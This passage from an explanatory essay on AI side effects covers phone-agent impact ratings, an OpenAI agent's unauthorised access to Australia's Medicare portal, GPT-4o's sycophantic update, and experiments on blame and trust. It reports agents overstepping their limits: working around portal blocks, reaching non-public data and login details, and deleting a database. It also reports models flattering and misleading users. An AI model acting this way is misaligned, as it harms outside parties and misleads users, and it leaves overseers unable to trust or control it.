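The researchers' "impact" scale measures how willing annotators are to let an agent act for them. An action counts as significant if the annotator would not delegate it to an agent, regardless of the damage it might cause. This makes the scale useful to designers deciding when an agent should stop and ask.

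The shares also don't describe ordinary phone use, because participants deliberately looked for actions that could cause trouble. In two older collections of phone tasks, AndroidControl and MoTIF, the annotators rated 7.8 and 1.9 percent of the sampled tasks as moderate or higher. Most of those tasks were browsing and searching. Researchers built the collections to test whether an agent can carry out instructions, and an agent could score very well on them without facing an action its user would want to stop.

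Two annotators rated each recording, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed on the overall level 95 percent of the time but on reversibility only 55.5 percent. The agreement on overall level may be high partly because of the harmless browsing tasks, if the figure includes them. The low agreement on reversibility suggests that people often can't tell from a few screenshots whether an action can be undone, even though that sounds like a matter of fact. A user who glances at an approval request has even less information.

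Annotators sometimes agreed about what an action did but disagreed about whether its effect was moderate or significant. Zhang and colleagues suggest that users could set their own rules. One user might let the agent do anything that affects nobody else, while another might insist on approving any action that changes how other people see them.

### Whether a model can tell when to ask

An agent that asks only about important actions has to recognise which actions are important. Zhang and colleagues tested five language models on the 209 recordings, first with a plain request for a rating and then with three kinds of prompt that included the taxonomy. The last row below is a comparison calculated from the annotators' ratings.

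| Model | Accuracy without the taxonomy | Best accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, text only | 32.5% | 55.5% |
| GPT-4, with screenshots | 25.8% | 58.4% |
| MM1.5 (Apple) | 34.9% | 49.8% |
| Ferret-UI (Apple) | 13.9% | 47.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 56.0% | 55.0% |
| Answering "moderate" every time | 49.3% | 49.3% |

The researchers emphasise that the taxonomy helped four of the five models. But a program that always answered "moderate" would have matched or beaten 14 of the 20 combinations of model and prompt. The best combination got 122 recordings right, only 19 more than that program. The models date from 2024, and current ones would very likely do better, though disagreements among the annotators limit how high a meaningful score can go.

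The errors were often overestimates of an action's impact. GPT-4 rated clearing a calculator's empty history as significant, perhaps because it based the rating on the idea of deletion and did not account for there being nothing to delete. Zhang and colleagues warn that such overestimates would lead to needless interruptions.

Because important actions are rare, an agent's needless interruptions can outnumber its useful ones, as false alarms do in phantom braking. Suppose an agent does 100 tasks a day and its user wants to approve 8 of them, about the share in AndroidControl. If the agent also stops for one in five of the remaining 92, it will make about 26 requests, of which about 18 will be unnecessary. After approving a dozen unnecessary requests, the user may well approve the next one without reading it, even if it is a request to delete data. The study did not test this, since its annotators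 rated recordings and never had to answer requests while doing something else. A designer could reduce the number of requests by letting the agent do anything the user can immediately undo without asking, but the agent would have to judge reversibility correctly, and the models did so only 47 to 67 percent of the time.

An approval request also has to be accurate. If Replit's agent had asked to delete the data, describing this as a harmless clean-up, Lemkin might have agreed. A list of the files or records that a command will change, generated by a separate program, would be more reliable than the agent's own description.

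Scoring task completion and unwanted changes separately would help developers compare agents. An agent that completes 90 percent of its tasks but deletes something in 3 percent of them may be worse for most users than one that completes 80 percent and deletes nothing, yet it would score higher on task completion alone. *The Helpful Agent Problem*, the study of agents that did favours for other teams, scored the two separately.

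The draft taxonomy had no category for effects on other people until the workshop participants' discussions led the researchers to add one. It covers effects such as exposing a contact's information without their consent. However, an approval request goes to the user, not the contact.

### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened files belonging to people unconnected with its task. Qubit's *Üdv, az OpenAI biztonsági csapata* (2026) reported that the agent was supposed to find out how much the Australian state of Victoria spends per person on medicines for skin diseases. When it couldn't find the figure, it took steps nobody had authorised.

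Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents that the government released in November. The agent was internal to OpenAI and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It first tried and failed to reach non-public data at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then retrieved both public and non-public data from a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance. This happened early on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States, so news reports give both dates.

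Opening the files was a less typical side effect than breaking the vase in the classic example, because it was a step toward the answer, while the vase was merely in the robot's way. It was still an unwanted result of work on a legitimate task. A careful researcher would have reported that the figure wasn't available. The slack method would not let an agent do that while there was any way to reach the goal, so a ban on unauthorised access seems to need priority over the task.

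The immediate damage was small. OpenAI wrote in an email to Services Australia, which runs the portal, that the agent had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. The company said it had found no evidence that the agent had deleted anything or accessed patient records, personal information or login details. According to Qubit, OpenAI's later apology acknowledged that the agent had obtained login details, which would mean the email understated the effect.

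Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) compared the Medicare case with earlier Australian data breaches, which harmed far more people. A 2022 breach at the telephone company Optus exposed the details of 9.5 million customers, and one at the insurer Medibank affected about 9.7 million people.

### Minor and unacceptable

Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the incident's impact "relatively minor", while the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the incident "obviously unacceptable", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. These statements are compatible because Albanese was objecting to what the agent did after the portal blocked it, when he said it "found a way around those blocks". In November he said the direct implications were minor but there might be more serious ones in other areas. On that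 view, the case matters mainly as evidence of what similar agents might do to a hospital or a bank.

Marles also said that the agent's contact with three other public bodies appeared "entirely normal". OpenAI's apology, published a few days later, contradicted this. According to Qubit's summary of the company's fuller account (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*), the agent had also got into a crime-mapping application in New South Wales and a health data system in Victoria. Marles had presumably described what he knew at the time. His mistake shows how much an early judgement of severity depends on information from the company responsible.

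The delay in telling the government caused at least as much anger as the access itself. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, but the company didn't email the government until 10 September, 84 days after the event. The email went to an address for tips from the public, which receives a lot of spam and which staff check once a day. Services Australia opened it almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learnt of the incident nine days after the email, so the government caused part of the delay. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had learnt it was better to inform people even with partial information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

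The government's systems did not detect the access in the Medicare case. OpenAI found it only while reviewing old records after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, an American AI company, in July. Without that more conspicuous incident, the access might never have been discovered. Outsiders could not have complained about it because they did not know it had happened, which is also why owners rarely complain about accidental recordings.

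Some experts wanted harsher consequences. "We would prosecute humans who did such hacking," said Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, which has a sponsorship agreement with OpenAI, in TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). The comparison is awkward because prosecutors would normally try to show a human hacker's intent, and Kwon called the breaches accidental. To avoid this problem, a government review suggested a new offence of "failure to prevent", which would make a company liable if its model did harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, which include considering reforms to criminal law. The government also plans an AI safety regulator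 that could penalise companies for not reporting incidents quickly.

It is harder to establish what ordinary Australians thought. The Straits Times cited a JWS Research poll in which 44 percent saw AI as a risk, 17 percent saw it as an opportunity, and another 28 percent were conflicted. JWS Research ran the poll in August, before anyone outside OpenAI knew about the portal, so it measured attitudes to AI before the news and can't show how people reacted to it. Medicare is a trusted institution and the story dominated headlines, so some people may have reacted to the word "Medicare" without learning that no patient records were involved. A survey that described the same access to a tax office or a weather service would help separate concern about the agent from concern about health data.

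### Whether testing catches the severe cases

In 2021 Saisubramanian and colleagues argued that researchers should pay more attention to side effects of moderate severity, partly because developers already deal with the catastrophic ones. They wrote that AI systems "in general are carefully designed and tested for such failures before deployment". This was reasonable for the cars and robots they mostly had in mind, but Waymo's later trouble with school buses shows that it did not always hold even for cars.

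In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because tests had found that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Qubit reported that it had also been more inclined to mislead users. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website* described this as a failed safety evaluation. The testing worked, since it caught the problem before customers could use the model on their files. There are probably more such successes than the public knows about, because a company that fixes a model before release has little reason to announce it.

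Replit's deletion is evidence against the 2021 claim. Customers were already using the agent, and the danger was easy to foresee, because software companies have long kept live data separate from experiments to prevent such losses. Masad said that the deletion should never have been possible, but the company introduced automatic separation only afterwards. Without a working rollback, the same deletion could have ended a small business, and testers would have had the same chance to catch it. That weakens one possible defence of the claim, which is that a deleted database is not a catastrophe, particularly when the owner gets it back.

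The Medicare case weakens the claim more because the agent did the harm during testing. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) states that the company's models accessed the websites "during internal training and evaluation". Saisubramanian and colleagues treated the period before deployment as the time to find problems. That mostly works for a robot in a laboratory, which can damage only the laboratory's own property, but an agent with internet access can affect strangers before its developer releases it.

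The testing also did not catch the behaviour at the time. If an evaluation records only whether an agent finds the right statistic, getting it from a locked portal counts as a success. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, said that tests should examine how agents complete a task as well as whether they do. Examining methods takes much more work, given that OpenAI's later review covered billions of runs. Kwon told the inquiry that the company would monitor models more closely during training and was checking its agents' tests back to November 2025 for other breaches.

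## A chatbot update that flattered its users

Testing can also miss a side effect because the people in the test like it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version praised users and agreed with them too much, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and began withdrawing it the following Monday.

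### How approval gained too much weight

To update a model, OpenAI first trains it on good answers written by people or other models. It then has the model answer prompts, scores the answers with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. OpenAI also decides how much each signal counts.

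The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes involving memory and more recent data. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Some invented figures show how this can happen. Suppose a user asks whether a weak business plan is ready. The primary signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user approval gives them 0.5 and 0.9. The total depends on the weights:

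| Weight of user approval | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 30% | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

If one change raises the weight of approval from 20 to 30 percent, the frank answer still scores higher than the flattering one, and an engineer who tests that change alone finds nothing wrong. After a second increase of the same size, the flattering answer scores higher, and training pushes the model toward flattery.

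OpenAI said only that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and had probably amplified the shift. That caution seems right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three datasets of human preferences between answers. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Raters do not simply reward flattery, so penalizing all agreement would also penalize many good answers.

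### What the tests measured

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, had experts try the model, and conducted an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and looking at their ratings and usage. The automated results generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. None of the release tests measured flattery specifically. The safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users rather than people who hope to hear that a bad plan is good.

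Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the numbers were favourable, and OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

An A/B test that measures approval can't reveal a problem that raises approval. Owners would presumably give a robot a lower rating for splashing the wall, but users give a chatbot higher ratings when it flatters them.

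OpenAI does not explain why the full release went badly so soon after users in the trial had liked the model. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that users complained that the model was obsequious. Perhaps people rate answers one at a time, and a compliment on a question is pleasant until the user notices, after twenty or so, that every question gets one. Average ratings can also stay high while a minority of users is appalled.

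By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it wanted. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, and on Monday it started a full rollback to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback did not reverse any decisions people had made on the updated model's advice. OpenAI also promised to test for flattery and to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B test results look good.

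### Less willing to apologise

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how flattering answers affect the way people treat others. They first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, endorse what a user has done. One set of questions used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had voted against the writer of each post, but the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of cases.

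In one example from the study, reported by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top-voted human reply said the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish with them. GPT-4o's answer described the person's intention to clean up as "commendable" and the park's failure to provide bins as unfortunate.

The paper's headline figure is that models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did. This seems to mean percentage points, because the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. The rates leave out answers that took no side. For 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models' average endorsement rate was 47 percent. But the median model took a clear side on only 1,432 of them, so a typical model endorsed roughly one in ten of all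 the statements, which is still several hundred harmful actions.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined being someone Reddit readers had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The last two columns compare people who received endorsement with those who received criticism.

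| Experiment | People | What else varied | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict | 804 | Warm or machine-like style | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict | 801 | Reply said to come from a person or an AI | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | Nothing | +25% | −10% |

Repairing the conflict meant apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. The effects were smallest for real conflicts, perhaps because people already had firm opinions about them. In messages to the other person in the dispute, 75 percent of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received endorsement.

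The flattered participants nonetheless rated the replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality. They also trusted the source more and were 13 percent more willing to return to it. People who were told that a reply came from an AI rated it lower, but it influenced their judgement no less.

The main weakness of the experiments is that they had no neutral condition, which was left out because participants often took "neutral" replies as agreement. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference comes from flattery making people more stubborn and how much from criticism making them more contrite. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did compare a flattering chatbot with a neutral one, in a study of 1,099 people. They found that one conversation with the flattering chatbot did not increase blame of the other person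 or reduce perspective-taking. They measured something slightly different, so the results don't contradict each other, but criticism may well explain part of what Cheng and colleagues found.

Being less willing to apologise is also harmful only if an apology was due. That was a reasonable assumption for the imagined conflicts, which Reddit readers had voted on. For the real conflicts, the researchers had only the participant's side of the story, and some participants who saw no reason to apologise may have been right.

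### One answer, three judgements

Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he was right to miss his sister's wedding for a work trip. The answer reassures him, and he clicks the thumbs-up. Six months later he wishes the chatbot had told him to call her, which she would have wanted from the start.

A definition of negative side effects based on what people want gives three results here. Nothing went wrong by the man's rating, but the reassurance did harm by his later judgement. The answer also hurt his sister, who never used the chatbot, whether or not he ever regrets it. Anyone who calls an effect "undesired" therefore has to specify who doesn't want it and when.

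There is some evidence that users' immediate and later judgements differ. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for exchanges that could distort users' beliefs or lead them to hand over value judgements and personal decisions to the chatbot. The most common kind of severe case occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users who had sent messages drafted by Claude later expressed regret, using phrases such as "it wasn't me". The researchers could see only single conversations, so they would have missed regret expressed elsewhere.

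Asking people for their opinion later may not solve this. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the April update, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. In a study of 1,364 people, Ibrahim and colleagues had some participants discuss personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot every other day for three weeks, while the rest had no chatbot. Those with the flattering chatbot felt more understood by it than those with the neutral one, and the feeling grew faster. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real-life social contact than the neutral group, rating it 5.51 out of 7 against 5.70.

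A company that surveyed these users about its chatbot after three weeks would have counted flattery as a success. It would have found the small negative side effect only by asking the users about their friends.

### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

GPT-4o remained ChatGPT's default model until 7 August 2025, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it for most users. Many of them protested, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Many of the protesters missed a warmth that they could not find in the newer models. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that users called GPT-4o's successors "cold" and "soulless", and a Japanese commenter quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) described the old model as "like a friend of my heart". The protesters were not asking for the April update, which OpenAI had withdrawn months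 earlier.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model, and 13 percent described depending on it, mostly for work. Others objected to having no say, and one compared OpenAI to "a tyrant parent yanking the plate away". Of the posts with words such as "forced", 52 percent made claims about users' rights, compared with 15 percent of posts with little or no such language, but the first group had only 31 posts.

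Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, covered a longer period and analyzed 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 percent mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31 percent its style or the quality of its answers, and 29 percent users' rights. These shares are approximate because Wu had GPT-4o mini, a smaller model from the same family, classify the posts.

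Both studies cover people who posted under a protest hashtag, and neither can show how many other users agreed with them. OpenAI (2026) put the share of users who still chose GPT-4o each day at 0.1 percent. If that is a share of all users, the total includes people on free accounts who may not have had the option. With hundreds of millions of users, even 0.1 percent could be several hundred thousand people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that some of them were building their own versions of the model before it disappeared.

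### Whether to override approval

The best argument for trusting users is that nobody else is better placed to decide what a conversation is worth to them, least of all a company that profits from it. If OpenAI lets its testers' impressions overrule its users' ratings, it replaces the preferences of millions with the taste of a few employees. Sharma and colleagues worry about what users approve of, but they also warn that a system that substitutes its own value judgements for the user's risks disempowering that person, even when the intentions behind it are good.

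Users also differ in which chatbot they prefer. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try all three of their chatbots and choose one to continue with. The flattering one was chosen by 54.6 percent, who were more likely to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. Offering a choice of styles could serve both groups, and OpenAI has since added settings for warmth and enthusiasm.

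A company could argue for overriding users' approval without claiming to know what is good for them. Somebody who asks whether they were in the wrong presumably wants to find out. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments frequently described the flattering models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Unlike smart speaker owners, who may never notice an accidental recording, these people had read the flattery and still did not recognise it. Their approval was based on a mistake about what they had received, so a company that disregards it may be giving them what they asked for.

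These two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because a thumbs-up is a reaction to one answer, while picking a style from a menu is a decision about how to use the product. OpenAI can respect that decision without training its models on thumbs-up ratings. But users should know what they are choosing, and the three chatbots that Ibrahim and colleagues offered had no labels. Most participants chose the one that was pleasant to talk to, without knowing that the researchers had designed it to agree with them. Repeating the experiment with labels would show how many people knowingly choose agreement.

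One researcher cited in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* treats attachment itself as a safety concern, because a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. This is a reason to be careful with the protesters' testimony, but not to dismiss it, because people also defend friends and doctors who have been kind to them, and few would take that alone as a sign of harm.

The man's sister has no say in the settings he chooses, so her interests need protection whatever he prefers. Protecting them may not require a cold chatbot. In Cheng and colleagues' first experiment, how right people felt and how willing they were to repair the conflict depended on whether the reply endorsed their actions. A warm style made no significant difference to either. A company could therefore let users have as much warmth as they like and still train its models not to tell them they were right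 when they were wrong. It is unknown whether that would have satisfied the people who mourned GPT-4o.

### A side effect or a wrong goal

The flattery looks more like the result of a wrong goal than a side effect, because OpenAI trained the model partly to win users' approval, and flattery won it. In its first account, OpenAI described the flattery as a side effect, writing that qualities such as being supportive "can have unintended side effects".

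Whether flattery counts as a side effect depends partly on the request. If someone asks for a spreadsheet formula and gets a correct one with three sentences of praise, the praise is a side effect because it is added to the intended result. If someone asks whether they behaved badly and gets false reassurance, the chatbot has failed at its task. Even then, the harm to another person who never receives an apology is a side effect.

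Engineers who see flattery as a side effect would keep the approval signal and add a penalty or a test, while those who see it as the result of a wrong goal would change the signal or reduce its weight. OpenAI promised some measures of each kind. A penalty could probably deal with gratuitous praise, which is easy to detect. It would work less well for false reassurance, because someone must first determine whether the user was right, usually from only the user's account.

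Calling the flattery a "side effect" also affects blame, because the term makes it sound like an accident. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a reply to Cheng and colleagues in *Science*, calls it a "predictable by-product" of training on user preferences. OpenAI acknowledged that its staff had been discussing the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for a while before April, but the company had not yet added a test for it to the release process.

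Flattery has not fallen steadily in newer models. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compared three generations of Google's Gemini and found that the average flattery score rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in 3.0. The rise was statistically reliable but small overall, and concentrated in certain categories and versions. Anthropic's own audit, as reported in *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), gave Claude Opus 5.5 an average of 1.60 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, against 1.77 for Opus 5. The audit combines unprompted praise, agreement and contrition in one score, so the score can improve when compliments disappear, even if the model still sides with users who behaved badly.

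## Experiments on what makes a machine's harm seem serious

Real incidents differ in too many ways to show which feature of a harm makes people take it seriously. The Medicare case involved trespass, a trusted institution, a foreign company and a long delay in telling the government. In an experiment, researchers can write versions of one event that differ in only one feature, for example whether anyone falls ill, and show each version to a different group. Comparing the groups' answers shows how much that feature matters, at least to people reading about the event.

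### Foreseeing a harm and intending it

The best-known experiment on how people judge side effects involved no machines. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, asked 78 people in a Manhattan park to read a short story. In it, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants profit. The programme goes ahead, and the environment is harmed. Half of the participants read the same story with "help" in place of "harm".

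Of those who read the harmful version, 82 percent said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. Only 23 percent of those who read the helpful version said he had helped it intentionally, although he cared just as little about the side effect. Knobe got a similar result from 42 people with a story about a lieutenant who wants to capture a hill and doesn't care what happens to his soldiers. When his order put the soldiers in the line of fire, 77 percent said he had put them there intentionally. When it took them out of the line of fire, 30 percent said he had done that intentionally. *The Knobe Effect*, a review of this research, lists replications with other stories, cultures and age groups.

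Participants also gave a lot of blame for the harmful side effects (4.8 on a scale from 0 to 6) and little praise for the helpful ones (1.4). Knobe suggests that this may explain why they called the harmful effects intentional more often, with people judging an effect intentional partly because they blame someone for it. Participants who gave more blame or praise were more likely to call the effect intentional (a correlation of 0.53), but some of that correlation would arise anyway, because both answers were higher for the harmful stories. Changing one word also changed the chairman's character, since dismissing a warning about harm is callous, while dismissing an unexpected benefit only shows a lack of interest in it.

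The law recognizes more levels of culpability than "intentional" and "unintentional". *Defining and Identifying the Legal Culpability of Side Effects Using Causal Graphs* (Ashton, 2022) lists four. A person acts with purpose if the harm is their aim, and with knowledge if they know it is almost certain. They are reckless if they foresee the harm and carry on anyway, and negligent if a reasonable person would have foreseen it. The chairman acted with knowledge, so he can be culpable even if he never aimed to harm the environment.

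Ashton worries that computer scientists who call a harm a side effect tacitly reduce responsibility for it, and proposes a stricter test, under which anything that had to happen for the system to reach its goal counts as intended. A cook who wants an omelette, for example, intends to break the eggs. By this test, opening the non-public files in the Medicare portal was intended if OpenAI's agent needed them for its answer.

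Knobe's result suggests that people would judge a maker harshly for a side effect it knew about. iRobot knew that its vacuums could smear dog mess, so it was closer to the position of Knobe's chairman than an unaware maker would be. But iRobot also warned owners and never said that it didn't care, so people might well judge it more leniently.

### Blaming a person, a company or a robot

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, put a machine in a position similar to the chairman's. In their story, Jarvis manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. The story has 12 versions, which differ in three ways. Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting company, or a robot with AI that can make its own decisions. Jarvis either knows about the pollution or doesn't. The season is either dry, and severe pollution makes many people ill, or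 rainy, and hardly any pollution remains and nobody falls ill. Each of 513 American participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk, read one version, so about 43 people read each.

Participants rated how wrong the action was and how much blame Jarvis deserved on scales from 1 to 7. The table gives effect sizes as partial η² (eta squared), the share of the variation in ratings that a factor explains after removing what the other factors explain. By convention, 0.01 is small, 0.06 medium and 0.14 large.

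| What varied | Effect on wrongness | Effect on blame |
|---|---|---|
| Whether Jarvis knew about the pollution | 0.189 | 0.219 |
| Whether people fell ill | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| Whether Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot | 0.001 | 0.038 |

Jarvis's knowledge affected participants' judgments far more than whether anyone fell ill. Participants may still have cared about the illness, since the questions concerned only Jarvis's action and blame. Blame ratings are therefore a poor measure of severity, because someone can think that poisoning a town's water is terrible and still hardly blame an employee who didn't know the fertiliser was dangerous.

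In a preprint of the study, Stuart and Kneer predicted that participants would blame the employee most, the company less and the robot least. But participants blamed the company about as much as the employee, and the robot somewhat less. They were about as willing to say that the robot knew about the pollution as to say that the employee or the company did. The researchers also offered weaker descriptions, such as that the robot "knew" in quotation marks, but participants did not prefer these.

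People usually get more blame when the outcome is worse, but in the dry season participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did. Stuart and Kneer call this the inverse outcome effect. They suggest that people sense, to some degree, the danger that blaming a robot will excuse the humans responsible. This is plausible, since a reader who learns of victims may start to think about the farming company behind the robot. But the study did not measure how much blame participants thought the company deserved. The statistical evidence is also weak, with a *p*-value of 0.047 when the robot knew about the pollution and 0.078 when it did not.

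The experiment had no version in which the fertiliser improved the groundwater, so it can't show whether people judge a robot's harmful and helpful side effects as differently as they judge the chairman's. The preprint lists a question about whether Jarvis polluted the water "intentionally", but the published version leaves it out.

Several other experiments have compared humans and machines that do the same thing. The table draws on Stuart and Kneer's review of these experiments and includes their own result.

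| Scenario | Whom participants blamed more |
|---|---|
| A car accident | The AI driver |
| Failing to divert a runaway trolley, so that several people die instead of one | The machine, especially if it did not look human |
| Diverting the trolley, so that one person dies | The human |
| Deciding on a prisoner's parole using racist assumptions | Neither |
| Events based on real cases, such as a bot posting hate speech | The human |
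| Fertiliser that makes people ill | The human |

Banks (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, summarises earlier research as finding that people generally blame AI more than humans for similar behaviour. The trolley and car results suggest that who gets more blame depends heavily on the story. In the trolley story, people seem to expect a machine to compare the numbers and save the larger group. One proposed explanation for the car result is that readers can imagine making the human driver's mistake themselves, so they forgive it more easily.

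The results for cars and for fertiliser also conflict on how the size of the harm affects blame. The extra blame for AI drivers grew as accidents became more harmful, but participants blamed the robot in the potato field less when the harm was greater. Perhaps the difference arises because the farming story names a company that readers can hold responsible, while an AI driver replaces the person they would normally blame.

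How capable a machine seems also affects how much people blame it. In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (Kneer and Stuart, 2021), participants judged an AI system that risked poisoning people with a new fertiliser. The more sophisticated its thinking seemed to them, the more they blamed it. In another experiment in the 2021 review, people blamed a robot more when it seemed to have failed through lack of effort than through lack of ability. A company that advertises its robot as intelligent might therefore shift blame from itself to the robot.

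### Large errors and late errors

The survey on splashing robots was meant to measure something closer to trust, or whether people would rely on the machine next time, than to blame for what had already happened. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) tested how one mistake affects trust. They asked 364 people to imagine being either a military operator looking for security risks or a social media moderator protecting children from harmful images. Each participant watched an AI classifier label 14 images.

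Most participants saw the classifier make one mistake, flagging a harmless image as dangerous. The mistake was severe or mild and came first, last or at a random point. The other participants saw no mistakes. Everyone then rated their trust in the classifier from 1 to 5. Beforehand, 117 other people had judged which mistakes were severe, a step that the survey on splashing robots did not report.

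| Participants | Average trust |
|---|---|
| All assigned to severe mistakes | 3.03 |
| All assigned to mild mistakes | 3.27 |
| Mistake came first | 3.11 |
| Mistake came last | 3.01 |
| Severe mistake came last | 2.72 |
| Mild mistake came last | 3.35 |

Severity lowered trust by about a quarter of a point on average. Freel and colleagues report a partial η² of 0.04, but the value calculated from their test statistic (*F* = 4.28, with 1 and 348 degrees of freedom) is about 0.01, a small effect. The main analysis may understate the effect because it divides even the people who saw no mistake into "severe" and "mild" groups. When the researchers left those people out, severity (*p* = 0.043) and timing (*p* = 0.047) both remained significant, but only just.

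A severe mistake reduced trust most when it came last. "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one," one participant wrote. Freel and colleagues attribute this to recency bias, the tendency to give recent events more weight. No correct classifications follow a final mistake to restore trust, and participants rated their trust soon after seeing it. Those who saw the mistake first then saw 13 images classified correctly, and several reported changing their minds. A company that asks customers for a rating just after a successful task could therefore overestimate how much error they tolerate.

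In the military role, people who saw a severe, late mistake rated their trust 0.85 points lower than those who saw none. In the moderator role, the difference was 0.55 points and not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that such mistakes mainly damage trust when the stakes are high. But a significant result in just one role does not establish that the roles differ, especially with only about 23 people in each of the 16 groups. The drop for moderators was about two-thirds as large as for military operators, and the role itself had no significant overall effect.

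Earlier robot studies, which Freel and colleagues summarise, have conflicting results on when an error most damages trust. Luebbers and colleagues (2024) also found that a robot lost the most trust when it failed at the end of a task. In an experiment with a companion robot, however, Rossi and colleagues found that severe errors did more damage at the beginning than at the end. Unlike a single wrong label, an early mistake by a companion may affect how people interpret everything it does afterwards. Rossi and colleagues, and later Freel and colleagues, found that errors with severe consequences reduced trust most. Other researchers have instead proposed a threshold effect, in which any noticeable error reduces trust by about the same amount.

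A mistake can even make people like a robot more. *Designing with Fallibility* (Muravyov and Cila, 2026) mentions an experiment in which researchers did this by deliberately introducing errors, and people responded with glances and laughter. But people may still not rely on a robot they like. For example, someone might laugh when a robot drops a plastic cup but not let it carry wine glasses.

Freel and colleagues tested only false alarms, because people react differently when a system misses a real danger. Their results may apply to a car that brakes for a shadow but provide little evidence about one that fails to brake for a child.

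### What people call bad behaviour

In all of these experiments, the researchers decided in advance what counted as harm or error. Cameron, Castle-Green and colleagues note in *A Taxonomy of Domestic Robot Failure Outcomes* that this is typical of research on robot failure. They instead held workshops where 9 robotics experts and 16 members of the public discussed what would count as failure for a robot that loads a dishwasher. The groups then debated how likely each failure was and, separately, how much it would matter.

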